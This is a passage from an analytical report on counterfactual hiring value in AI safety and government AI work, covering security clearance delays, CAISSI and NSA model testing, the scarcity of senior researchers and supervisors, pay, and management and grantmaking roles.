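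Averages over the fastest 90% also leave out the slowest cases. If contractors' investigations resembled the rest, an average of 60 days for the fastest 90% and 97 days for everyone would mean that the slowest 10% took about 430 days on average ((97 − 0.9 × 60) / 0.1). The true figure is lower if contractors' cases are generally slower. But applicants with complicated foreign ties are more likely to be in the slowest 10%, so an employer deciding whether to wait for a particular AI researcher should not assume an average wait. The council is now switching to counting all cases.

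Older figures are less reliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that more than 60% of the 2024 data it examined from seven agencies was unreliable. Of the data on processing times, 86% was inaccurate, and about a third of it was wrong by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that did not follow official guidance, so much of the data that Congress and the public saw from 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Officials told the auditors that they had corrected the method for data from the 2025 fiscal year onwards, so the 2026 figures should be free of that error. However, the office that oversees the system has not yet adopted the audit's recommendation for a process to check the data it receives.

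The trend may also be worsening. DCSA's backlog rose from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June.

### What an existing clearance is worth

The three-year job in the earlier calculation produces 100 a year with the candidate, 80 with the replacement hire and 20 if it is left vacant. Suppose the job requires a Top Secret clearance, which takes eight months to get, and nobody can do any of the work without one.

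| Candidate | Replacement hire | Candidate's contribution over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Already cleared | Needs clearance | 100 |
| Already cleared | Already cleared | 60 |
| Needs clearance | Needs clearance | 47 |
| Needs clearance | Already cleared | 7 |

A cleared candidate contributes 40 more if the replacement has to wait for a clearance than if the replacement is ready to start. In the last row of the table, an expert without a clearance who would be a quarter more productive than the runner-up adds almost nothing over three years if the runner-up can start eight months earlier. The expert's higher productivity would make a difference only in a longer job.

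These figures probably overstate the delay, because many people start work before the process ends. An agency can make a preliminary determination from a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick record checks, and let the person begin while the investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers being vetted do not have to wait for a final decision before starting.

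The 80% figure covers everyone the government vets, including people in low-risk jobs that involve no secrets, so the share of early starters among people hired for classified AI work could be much lower. Early starts jumped in mid-2026 partly because the Department of Agriculture had tripled its number of lowest-tier cases. Only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter, and the council has limited means of checking what they submit.

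A new employee who starts work before getting a full clearance needs an interim one to see secrets. An interim Secret clearance does not cover information about nuclear weapons design, NATO material or the codes that protect government communications. An interim Top Secret clearance covers more, but agencies seldom extend it to compartmented intelligence, which includes much of the material on foreign hackers and weapons programmes. Someone hired to compare an AI model's hacking ability with that of a hostile intelligence service might be unable to read intelligence on that service for the first eight months.

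Whether interim access is good enough depends on the job. An engineer who builds testing software can do nearly everything without classified information, so the delay hardly matters. If interim access let the replacement hire in the three-year job work for eight months at 50 a year, halfway between the rates for an empty post and a full one, the cleared candidate would add 80 instead of 100. The full eight-month advantage applies only in jobs that consist of classified analysis from the first day.

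### Many people have clearances, but few of them know AI

Security clearances are not rare either. ClearanceJobs reported about 984,000 contractor enrolments in DCSA's continuous checks, roughly a quarter of the total, so the system covers nearly four million people. Some of them hold positions of trust that involve no classified information. The War Department's count of people eligible for national security work also runs into the millions, although it leaves out the National Security Agency (NSA) and three other intelligence agencies and still includes some people who have left. A candidate whose only unusual qualification is a Top Secret clearance is therefore easy to replace.

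The combination of a security clearance and current AI expertise appears to be scarce. According to the surge-capacity report, which drew on interviews with officials and outside experts, most of the people who could respond to a dangerous AI incident work outside government. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. Universities have plenty of theoretical knowledge, but many of their researchers are not citizens. The most accessible outsiders are at federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND, which already work for the government and have cleared staff.

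The report found that government teams were small and overstretched, with less acute shortages at the national laboratories. It described a strong supply of cybersecurity staff but relatively few who also understood AI. One interviewee thought the cyber agencies were particularly short of people who could manage projects spanning both fields. This fits the earlier point about combinations of qualifications. Several million people hold the first qualification and perhaps some thousands hold the second, and the two groups have mostly followed different careers.

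Nobody knows exactly how small the overlap is. The report's interviewees said that the government has no comprehensive database of cleared AI security specialists, and that agencies often don't know each other's capabilities. An agency may believe that nobody can replace a departing specialist when a suitable person works at a New Mexico laboratory it has never contacted. It still can't fill the post until someone puts the two in touch.

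The report also covered emergencies, in which the government needs experts within days or weeks. An existing clearance is worth far more in a crisis, as in the earlier example of Covid-19, because an eight-month delay uses up less than a quarter of a three-year job but all of a one-month crisis.

### Why experts stay out of government

Most outside experts who are citizens could obtain a clearance, so other barriers may do more than vetting to limit the number of willing candidates. Equity seems to be the hardest barrier for company staff. Many hold shares or options in their employer, and federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own investments. An engineer with a large holding in OpenAI who joined a government testing team might have to sell it or stay away from OpenAI's models, even if those are the models the engineer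 knows best. Selling is unattractive for a short appointment, and restrictions on what former officials may do can continue after they leave.

Government posts can also pay much less than similar work elsewhere. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised an AI research scientist post at the US government's main civilian testing unit with a salary between $120,579 and $195,200. METR, a nonprofit doing similar work, has a top salary of $503,000, more than two and a half times the upper figure. Leading companies can also offer shares.

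Agencies can bring in outsiders in several ways, but each has limits. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits and share the cost, but it excludes for-profit companies. Agencies can appoint company employees as temporary experts, but these experts may not do work that regular staff already do. Schedule A appointments don't have that restriction, but they don't allow cost sharing. Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. Hiring managers may also lack the technical knowledge to judge applicants, and a company facing the same crisis as the government has good reason to keep its best people.

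A candidate who has no equity to sell and can accept a government salary is therefore harder to replace than the number of qualified people suggests. Unwillingness to sell equity or take a government salary may rule out more people than the citizenship and clearance requirements do.

A higher salary limit, a waiver or a rule letting employees put shares in a blind trust could enlarge the pool of candidates within a year. Someone who joined because nobody else would accept the terms would then be easier to replace.

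### People or posts at CAISSI

All this assumes that the government wants to hire. The clearest test of this assumption is a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates advanced AI models with the voluntary cooperation of the companies that build them. The unit began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

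When the unit was still called CAISI, it advertised for engineers and researchers under a special hiring power for occupations in which NIST has a "severe shortage of candidates". The power allowed managers to hire any qualified person without ranking the applicants or giving veterans preference. NIST used it in notices for the team that assesses the most capable models and the team that studies the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

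The phrase is a legal formula and doesn't show that few people could do these jobs. It applies to a whole occupation at NIST and would appear on the notice however many people applied. The formal requirements were not especially narrow. At the lower of the two grades, the assessment team wanted a year of experience showing technical understanding of machine learning or software engineering, together with AI research or software building and work on team projects. Applicants could count unpaid experience but not degrees. Tens of thousands of Americans probably met that minimum, although the managers presumably wanted someone much better.

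Other terms may have reduced the number of candidates. Applicants had to pass a drug test and disclose their finances every year, and could face a one-year trial period, after which the job would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest. An established engineer with a secure job might reasonably refuse these terms.

According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, none of the unit's six teams was hiring, so the number of applicants no longer mattered. The team that studies how AI performs in real use still accepted research associates through a National Academies scheme with two application rounds a year. NIST gave no reason for the halt. The teams may have been full, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the unit had just over 20 staff in late 2025 and the administration's AI plan had given it 17 separate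 tasks.

Money is more likely than a shortage of qualified citizens to limit hiring. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put the unit's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the middle of the salary range advertised in 2025, 20 staff cost about $3.2 million a year in wages and 60 would cost about $9.5 million, before benefits, computing or travel. The budget would not support a large expansion even if hundreds of excellent citizens applied.

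The unit has also lost people, including a series of leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it, but reversed the decision within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still completing the paperwork when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in the first Trump administration. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cited The Washington Post's explanation that the White House had realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

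Fall resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted an official saying the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director. In early November the unit still had no permanent head.

Burns presumably met the published citizenship requirement, since the department began the appointment, and had the kind of experience that the surge-capacity report found missing from government. An unwritten political condition still disqualified Burns. If the same condition applied to other candidates, it would exclude many of the people with the most relevant knowledge, because many of them have worked for Anthropic. But the episode concerned one prominent post during one dispute, so it is weak evidence about how the government treats applicants for technical jobs.

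When a unit has no post to fill, an outsider cannot contribute by joining it, however rare their skills. A hiring halt can make an employee with fairly common skills hard to replace, because their post may stay empty if they leave. In the three-year job, an employee whose post would otherwise stay empty for a year adds 120 by staying, twice as much as one whose replacement could start at once.

This argument for staying depends on the work being valuable. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter that cited reports that officials had told the unit to stop publishing its test results, and asked the White House to let publication continue. By November the unit had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office. An employee's work may be as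 useful as before if unpublished results still reach people who can act on them. But if nobody uses the results, keeping the employee could achieve little more than leaving the post empty, however small the staff.

### The NSA's new role in testing models

Some of the demand for government testers has moved to the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and defends sensitive US networks. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) instructed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the process.

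Developers can choose whether to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They cannot opt out of the assessment itself (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the government might not tell them the result. The NSA can test a model once it is on sale, so it needs testers even if no company volunteers early access.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported in August that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wanted access to every model on the market and described many conversations with the leading companies. He did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased system, so the voluntary programme may have been creating little work then. The White House had also told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

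The shift should make clearances more valuable for people who want to test AI models for the government. People without a clearance could in principle do much of CAISSI's work, such as writing security guidelines and publishing evaluations, but they cannot do the new tests because the process is classified. The NSA requires its employees to be citizens, to hold a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, and usually to take a polygraph test. Interim access is of little use for these jobs. Budd's letter also asked that CAISSI and the NSA work together, and if they do, more of CAISSI's staff will need high clearances.

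The number of new posts the order will create is less clear. It directed the government's personnel office to expand recruitment of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days through the US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme, but it set no hiring target and provided no funding. The NSA does not disclose how many AI specialists it has, so outsiders can see that the agency has more work to do but not whether it will hire people or reassign existing staff to do it.

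Reassignment would be the obvious first step, because the agency already employs many cleared people who understand hacking. Suppose it wants someone to design tests of whether a model can break into a power company's network. A candidate from an AI company may know much more about how to get the best performance from the model, but couldn't start for eight months or longer. The agency could instead reassign an NSA analyst who has the clearance and the hacking knowledge but would have to learn how to test AI models. The outside candidate's contribution then depends mainly on how quickly that analyst could learn.

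## Senior machine-learning research experience

Many AI safety nonprofits and companies struggle to find senior researchers, even though they can usually hire whomever they like. Seniority here means being able to choose questions worth studying, work on them without supervision and supervise other people's research. Years of experience are only a rough guide. Someone may spend ten years running experiments that a manager designed, while someone else may lead a small team four years after finishing a doctorate.

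Researchers do not always have all of these abilities. In interviews by yams, Jones and colleagues for MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), several interviewees at growing organisations said that people with strong research vision seemed to be worse at collaborative skills such as compromise. A job that only involves running a project alone therefore has a larger qualified pool than one that also involves leading a team, even if both adverts ask for a "senior researcher".

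### Why degrees and publications are weak evidence of seniority

A doctorate shows that someone completed a long project, usually with a supervisor who helped choose the question. Readers can seldom tell from a paper with eight authors who had the idea or who fixed the experiment when it failed. Neither is strong evidence of whether the person can help others do good research.

MATS (2026) provides some evidence on how well such records predict performance, using five cohorts of applicants to its own research fellowship. For three cohorts, its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme with the fellows' education and coding-test scores. For the two later cohorts, it also includes reviewers' scores for qualities such as publication record and research independence. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation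 in ratings. Publication record was the most consistent predictor. Coding-test scores helped predict admission but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings.

Each cohort's analysis covered only 55 to 67 people, so some of the apparent fit is probably due to chance. But mentors rate only admitted applicants, and the same information might predict performance better across all applicants. Most of the fellows are junior, and nobody rated their ability to supervise. The data therefore show that paper qualifications are a poor guide to early research performance, and it would be surprising if they were a much better guide to seniority.

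Employers rely instead on trusted references, because an organisation with hardly any time to supervise cannot afford to hire someone who turns out to need it. Similar references also help people get into the fellowship. Among applicants for summer 2026, mentors shortlisted 19.6% of those with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the others, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*

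There is less evidence that these references identify better researchers. In an earlier cohort, mentors rated the 32 fellows with an AI safety referee 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the 54 without one 7.31. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* shows that information about the referee did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings once the analysts had included the reviewers' scores. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research had slightly lower ratings than the rest. This fits the managers' complaint that professors praise everyone, but the sample is too small to support much.

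Employers overlook good researchers who lack a well-known referee, so a candidate who has one faces fewer serious rivals than there are capable researchers, and may therefore be harder to replace. This advantage would shrink if employers tested people directly. Some of the managers MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates, though less research would get done.

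### The shortage of people who can supervise

John Teichman of MATS conducted all 23 of the late-2025 interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. Most interviewees were team leads, programme leads, founders or hiring managers. They worked at AI companies, safety nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies, which MATS selected using its own knowledge of the field. Teichman presented the report as a synthesis of impressions, so it does not give the number of interviewees who held each view. Few interviewees worked on governance, and the findings are more reliable for technical research.

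The report's main finding was a shortage of supervisors, which held back even some organisations that had money to grow. MATS has an interest in how employers see its graduates, but this finding is inconvenient for MATS because it implies that many of them will struggle to find jobs.

Demand was different in 2024. Yams and colleagues conducted 31 interviews of 30 minutes to two hours and sorted researchers into three types. Connectors develop new research directions, Iterators run experiments quickly within existing ones, and Amplifiers mainly help other people work well, for example as research managers. Safety teams at the leading AI companies wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of planned experiments. Small nonprofits also wanted Iterators, because most had formed around one founder's idea and needed people to test it. Demand for Amplifiers rose as organisations approached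 20 staff.

Few employers in 2024 wanted another Connector, although many applicants to training programmes hoped to become one. One interviewee complained that plenty of people had big ideas but few of the ideas were good. Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record, but even a respected researcher might not suit a team whose leaders disagreed with their ideas. So someone with a rare ability to set research directions can still add little to an organisation that already has a direction and wants help with it.

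By late 2025, employers still preferred Iterators for their current openings, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI tools took over more of the routine experiments. The bigger change was that organisations described a shortage of particular kinds of worker in 2024 and a shortage of people to supervise them in 2025. This may be partly because MATS's later interviews covered more policy work. MATS has not formally checked how accurate the 2024 answers proved, and the 2024 interviewees disagreed about what the field would need next.

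### Thousands of juniors and few junior jobs

The number of people who need supervision has grown quickly. By one estimate, about 20 research fellowships in AI safety will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs one of them, says it accepts around 3% and similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. These rates make the competition look harsher than it is, because one person can apply to several programmes.

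Employers advertise few jobs for people who finish fellowships. The *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6% of them, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count leaves out the leading AI companies and unadvertised jobs, and covers a single day, so it cannot be used to estimate a fellow's chance of getting a job. About 80% of MATS's alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but MATS is one of the best-known programmes, and those alumni entered the field when fewer fellows were competing with them.

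A junior researcher is likely to be easy to replace. If a programme admits 3% of its applicants, some of those it rejects are probably almost as good as those it accepts. MATS's analysts thought reviewers could recognise the weakest applicants, but ranking people within the top fifth was largely guesswork. A junior researcher who beats hundreds of others to a place may on average do little better than the next applicant would have.

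The surplus of junior researchers has the opposite effect on senior ones, because anyone who can supervise will find capable people to work with almost immediately.

### How much supervision adds

Suppose a senior researcher produces work worth 100 units a year and supervises four juniors, who each produce 40 with supervision and 10 without it. The team produces 100 + 4 × 40 = 260 with the post filled and 40 with it empty. Filling the post therefore adds 220 units a year, 120 of which come from the juniors' higher output.

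How much of the 220 the candidate can count depends on what would have happened otherwise.

| If the candidate does not take the post | Candidate's contribution per year |
|---|---|
| The post stays empty | 220 |
| The replacement hire does research worth 80 but cannot supervise | 140 |
| The replacement hire does research worth 80 and supervises equally well | 20 |
| The post stays empty, but the candidate keeps an identical post that nobody else would fill | 0 |

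The gap between 140 and 20 comes entirely from supervision. A candidate who is a slightly better researcher than the next person adds little if that person can also lead the team. The candidate adds seven times as much if the employer can find other good researchers but nobody else who can supervise.

The last row describes a move between two AI safety organisations. The researcher adds 120 by supervising four juniors at the new employer, but four similar juniors at the old one lose their supervisor and produce 120 less, so the net gain from supervision is zero. If the researcher's own work is equally valuable in both places, the move achieves nothing overall. The new employer is still right to think it has made an excellent hire. If a colleague at the old organisation can take on two of the juniors, the loss there is 60 and the net gain from supervision is 60. If the researcher comes from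 a job unrelated to safety, the net gain from supervision is the full 120.

The example also assumes that the juniors are already employed and working badly, but an organisation without a supervisor often hires no juniors at all. If the senior researcher's arrival lets it recruit four people who would otherwise have left the field, each adds up to 40 to AI safety instead of 30, and the post adds up to 260. If another safety organisation would have supervised the same four people, hiring them adds nothing directly, but it frees their places there for others. Those places should be easy to fill, because so many fellows are looking for work.

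Supervision takes time from the senior researcher's own work. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus help from staff who follow their progress and deal with practical problems. At that rate, four juniors take up about a tenth of the senior researcher's week, which reduces the post's contribution from 220 to 210. If they take up half the week, the contribution falls to 170. Adding more juniors does not necessarily help. If eight juniors each get less attention and produce 25 instead of 40, the supervision gain is 8 × 15 = 120, the same as with four.

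The largest uncertainty is the difference between 40 and 10. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse junior AI safety researchers do without a supervisor. The closest good evidence on how losing a leading colleague harms researchers comes from medicine and biology.

### What happened when leading scientists died

It is hard to measure how much a scientist helps their colleagues, because good scientists choose to work with each other. Sudden deaths avoid this problem because they end collaborations for reasons unrelated to how the work is going. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010) studies 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. It follows 5,267 of their co-authors at American medical schools and compares nearly all of them with similar scientists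 whose eminent co-authors had not died.

After the death, the co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8%, measured by number of papers, with more weight given to those in frequently cited journals. The fall became clear after three or four years and did not reverse. The 5% figure counts only papers written without the scientist who died, so the loss went beyond their joint projects.

Azoulay and colleagues found a larger loss among co-authors whose research topics were most similar to the dead scientist's, at 12.2% for the quarter with the greatest overlap. The loss was also larger when the scientist had been very highly cited, but not when they had been unusually well funded. Co-authors who had worked with the scientist most closely or most recently, or at the same institution, did not lose significantly more than others. The economists concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of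 ideas.

A fall of 5% to 8% is small for any one co-author, but each scientist had 47 of them on average, so the total loss equalled the output of roughly two to four co-authors. That is a meaningful addition to what a leading researcher produces personally. The study is weak evidence on the supervision example, though, because it covered established academics, many of whom ran their own laboratories, and left out students and postdoctoral researchers who depended on the person who died. A junior who loses their only supervisor could lose far more than 8% of their output. The scientists who died were also exceptional, chosen from an elite of about 5% of the profession, and the economists expected much smaller effects from the deaths of ordinary co-authors. Most senior AI safety researchers are probably closer to the ordinary case.

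That study could not show whether other people filled the gap. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked at whole areas of research instead of individual co-authors. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, about half of them after a long illness, and used a text-matching program to find papers on the same topics as each scientist's last five years of work. This produced 3,076 narrow subfields, which they compared with more than 31,000 others where the leading scientist was still alive.

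After the death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. After five years, the increase from other scientists fully offset the decline among collaborators.

Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and they drew on newer research and less on the work of the scientist who had died. The change was greatest in subfields that had lost an especially prominent scientist. Of the 452 scientists who died, only three had recently sat on panels awarding federal research grants and another three had recently edited journals, so hardly any had been in a position to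 block newcomers. The economists suspected that outsiders had been reluctant to compete with somebody so eminent, though their evidence on why the newcomers came is weaker than their evidence that they came.

Collaborators can therefore badly miss a leading researcher who was also in the way of other people. This suggests that an AI safety team that loses its leading researcher will overestimate the loss to the field, because it sees its own work slow down but not who enters later. How much this matters depends on how long the field can wait. Newcomers took several years to make up for the collaborators' decline, and an AI safety team may care mostly about the next two years.

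Some of the conditions in the 2019 study may apply to AI safety. In 2024, funders of independent researchers told MATS that they preferred proposals on a few established research directions, including those of MATS mentors, to many speculative new ones. A prominent researcher's ideas could therefore decide what many newcomers work on, and might discourage people with different approaches. But Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to sciences that are organised differently, and AI safety is much younger than the subfields they studied. A lack of jobs also seems to keep more potential newcomers out of AI safety than fear of an eminent rival does.

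Death is an extreme comparison, because a researcher who changes employer can still publish and talk to former colleagues. The comparison is closer when someone joins a company that keeps their work secret. The newcomers in the study had been doing research elsewhere, so their old subfields lost some of what the new one gained. This matters less for AI safety, because a newcomer from ordinary machine learning is a gain for safety even if their old field loses their work.

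### High pay and opportunity cost

Senior machine-learning researchers can earn far more at AI companies than almost any safety nonprofit, university or government could pay. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 staff, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in one quarter of 2026 (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*), which comes to $107,000 per person per month, or about $1.3 million a year. Both averages include people who do no research. Meta offered some senior recruits packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and in some cases as much as $1 billion, according to CTech.

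Pay is a poor measure of how much better one researcher is than another. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for the most sought-after people at leading companies. A small advantage in ability can produce a gap of this size if one person's work reaches a huge market and several weaker people cannot do the same job together. Suppose a company has enough computing power for ten large experiments, and a star learns something useful from three of them while a very good researcher learns from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help, because the company cannot run more experiments. The star may be worth an enormous premium to a company with a billion users, but the very good researcher would still achieve two thirds as much.

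Part of the premium may also be unrelated to research ability. Epoch AI pointed out that senior staff know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies have not run, and that competition between the companies may push pay above the benefit of their work to society. A safety nonprofit should therefore not assume that someone earning 20 times as much as its own researchers would do 20 times as much good.

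What a researcher gives up by leaving a company depends on what they would have done there and who would replace them. Someone who was making models more capable gives up money they could have donated and perhaps some influence over colleagues, but no safety work. Half a million dollars a year would pay for only one researcher at METR's top salary, and METR's difficulty is finding that person. Donations are a poor substitute for a senior researcher where employers have money but lack people, although they can be valuable to an organisation that can find people but lacks the money to hire them.

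The calculation is less favourable for someone who already works on safety at a company. Suppose their work is worth 100 a year there and would be worth 100 at a nonprofit, where colleagues now cover 20 of it. The company can afford to immediately hire a replacement whose work is worth 80. The move adds 80 at the nonprofit and loses 20 at the company, a net gain of 60 a year. But the company may have recruited the replacement from another nonprofit, where their work was also worth 80 and colleagues can cover only 20 of it. That nonprofit then loses 60, so the chain of moves adds nothing. A senior safety researcher's move adds most to the field when the chain ends with someone who wasn't already working on safety.

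Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may change how many people are willing to make such a move. Compton (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* that the company's roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth $232 billion. That is an average of about $44 million each. The distribution is very unequal, and Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that at least 400 early employees would have $100 million or more. People this rich have much less reason to turn down a job over salary, and once they can sell their shares, they can also meet the conflict-of-interest rules that keep many company staff out of government.

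Anthropic's employees may also stay, retire or start companies. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question on the day trading began, and a few weeks later it is too early to answer. Even a small share moving to safety nonprofits could make a large difference to those organizations. If 35 of the 5,300 did so, they would be as many people as METR's entire staff in August.

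## Management and leadership experience

Researchers who leave Anthropic for safety nonprofits will need somebody to plan their projects, run payroll and persuade funders to cover their salaries. This work calls for management experience, which is far more common than research taste. Yet many AI safety employers say management jobs are harder to fill than research jobs.

### Research managers, operations heads and executives

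A research manager plans, supports and supervises other people's research but does not necessarily direct the science. At a training programme like MATS, this means following several fellows' projects at once and noticing when someone is stuck but hasn't said so. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), an advert with an October deadline, asked for two to five years' experience in any one of project management, people management, technical research, governance, mentoring or research management, so millions of people met the requirement on paper.

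In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* described research management as a substantial bottleneck, drawing on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. On this account, the pool of candidates is small mainly because the job requires some familiarity with safety research, and people who have it usually want to do research themselves. Research managers don't have to be great researchers, and 80,000 Hours thought that project managers and executive coaches could do the job well.

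A head of operations makes sure that an organisation can recruit, sign contracts and pay its staff. Accountants and lawyers can do parts of this work without knowing much about AI, but other parts, such as running a fellowship, involve judging which people and projects matter to the field. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) makes the strongest claim of a shortage. It reports that research adverts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while adverts for other jobs often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

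The post's writers had run training programmes for two years and spoken to about 30 senior leaders, but they based these figures on anecdotes and did not name the organisations. They also used the post to advertise a new training programme for people in such jobs, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage. However, in a small set of interviews with senior staff, mostly at governance and field-building organisations, the leader of a small research organisation said that operations hiring was not among their main problems, because a referral had filled the last vacancy.

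An executive of a growing organisation sets its priorities and hires other managers. AI safety is a young field, so few people in it have run a large team. 80,000 Hours thought that someone who had managed and grown a team of 30 or more could make a big difference at a leading AI safety organisation, even without much direct experience of AI. The evidence of a shortage is again anecdotal. An overview of the field's hiring needs from spring 2026 mentioned a few organisations that had searched for a leader for a long time. It added that the problem is hard to see from outside, because a researcher may take the job out of duty when a search fails. The post then looks filled, but the organisation has one fewer researcher and may have a poor manager.

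### Founders

Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that AI safety has too few founders. Researchers' applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year, and applications to become fellows were growing faster, but the number of researchers working in the field grew by only 25%. Kidd concluded that a lack of founders and training programmes was holding the field back. However, a lack of money or senior researchers could produce the same gap. Kidd also admitted to having a conflict of interest, as a founder, and less evidence than the claims needed.

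The 2026 overview found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. No incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) had published anything about a scarcity of promising applicants. The field might have enough potential founders but too little support for them.

A commenter on Kidd's post pointed out that founders need a different comparison from other candidates. An existing organisation can compare a candidate with the replacement hire, but for a founder the question is whether the organisation would exist without them. If not, the founder's contribution includes everything the organisation achieves, minus what its staff and money would have achieved elsewhere. This could be large even if thousands of people could found an organisation, provided none of them would have founded this one. Another commenter warned against starting the fifth company that tests AI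 models or the fourth that studies their inner workings. Staff at a fifth testing company could probably have worked at one of the other four, so its founder may add little.

### Grantmakers and unspent money

A grantmaker finds projects worth funding, judges the people behind them and makes the case to whoever controls the money. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, the job requires at least a basic understanding of AI safety, and ideally professional experience in the field. It also requires good judgement about people, which someone might have shown by hiring staff who went on to do well. In March 2026, a former grantmaker estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were full-time AI safety grantmakers, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. The estimate took 20 minutes, and its author had little confidence in it.

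The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. Even if all 60 grantmakers worked there, each would have to direct about $17 million that year.

Marcus Abramovitch argued in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a small number of grantmakers doesn't prove a shortage, because a field needs fewer people to give money away than to use it. With about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker would be responsible for 28 people, or roughly three organisations of average size. Many grants are also renewals that need little investigation. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the more relevant number was how many people could work on AI safety if funded.

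Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, gave more direct evidence. He wrote that the organisation often hires fewer new grantmakers than it planned, and that when a strong candidate declines, it usually ends up with one fewer grantmaker. It had also extended its deadline because too few people had applied. This looks like threshold hiring, so each new hire probably raises the number of grantmakers by nearly one. However, Muehlhauser was writing to attract applicants, and 80,000 Hours, which made a similar case, receives most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

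Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move at least $30 million in the first year. The counterfactual contribution is smaller, because the money would still exist if nobody took the job. Suppose each year of delay makes a grant do 20% less good. If the funder catches up after one year, the grantmaker's work is worth the same as $6 million of prompt grants. If the backlog lasts five years, the figure is about $20 million (30 × (1 − 0.8⁵)). It is higher if the best projects cannot wait. Coefficient Giving once gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. One of its grantmakers thought the new organisation would probably not have been founded if the decision had been slower.

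The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that the money had to wait for new hires. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars, and Alexander named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some good organisations were trying to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and that others were in its queue. Most of the new staff's time would go into spotting gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far more work per dollar than judging applications. A funder willing to decide faster could still give out some of the money without hiring, which would raise the empty-post value and reduce what each new grantmaker adds.

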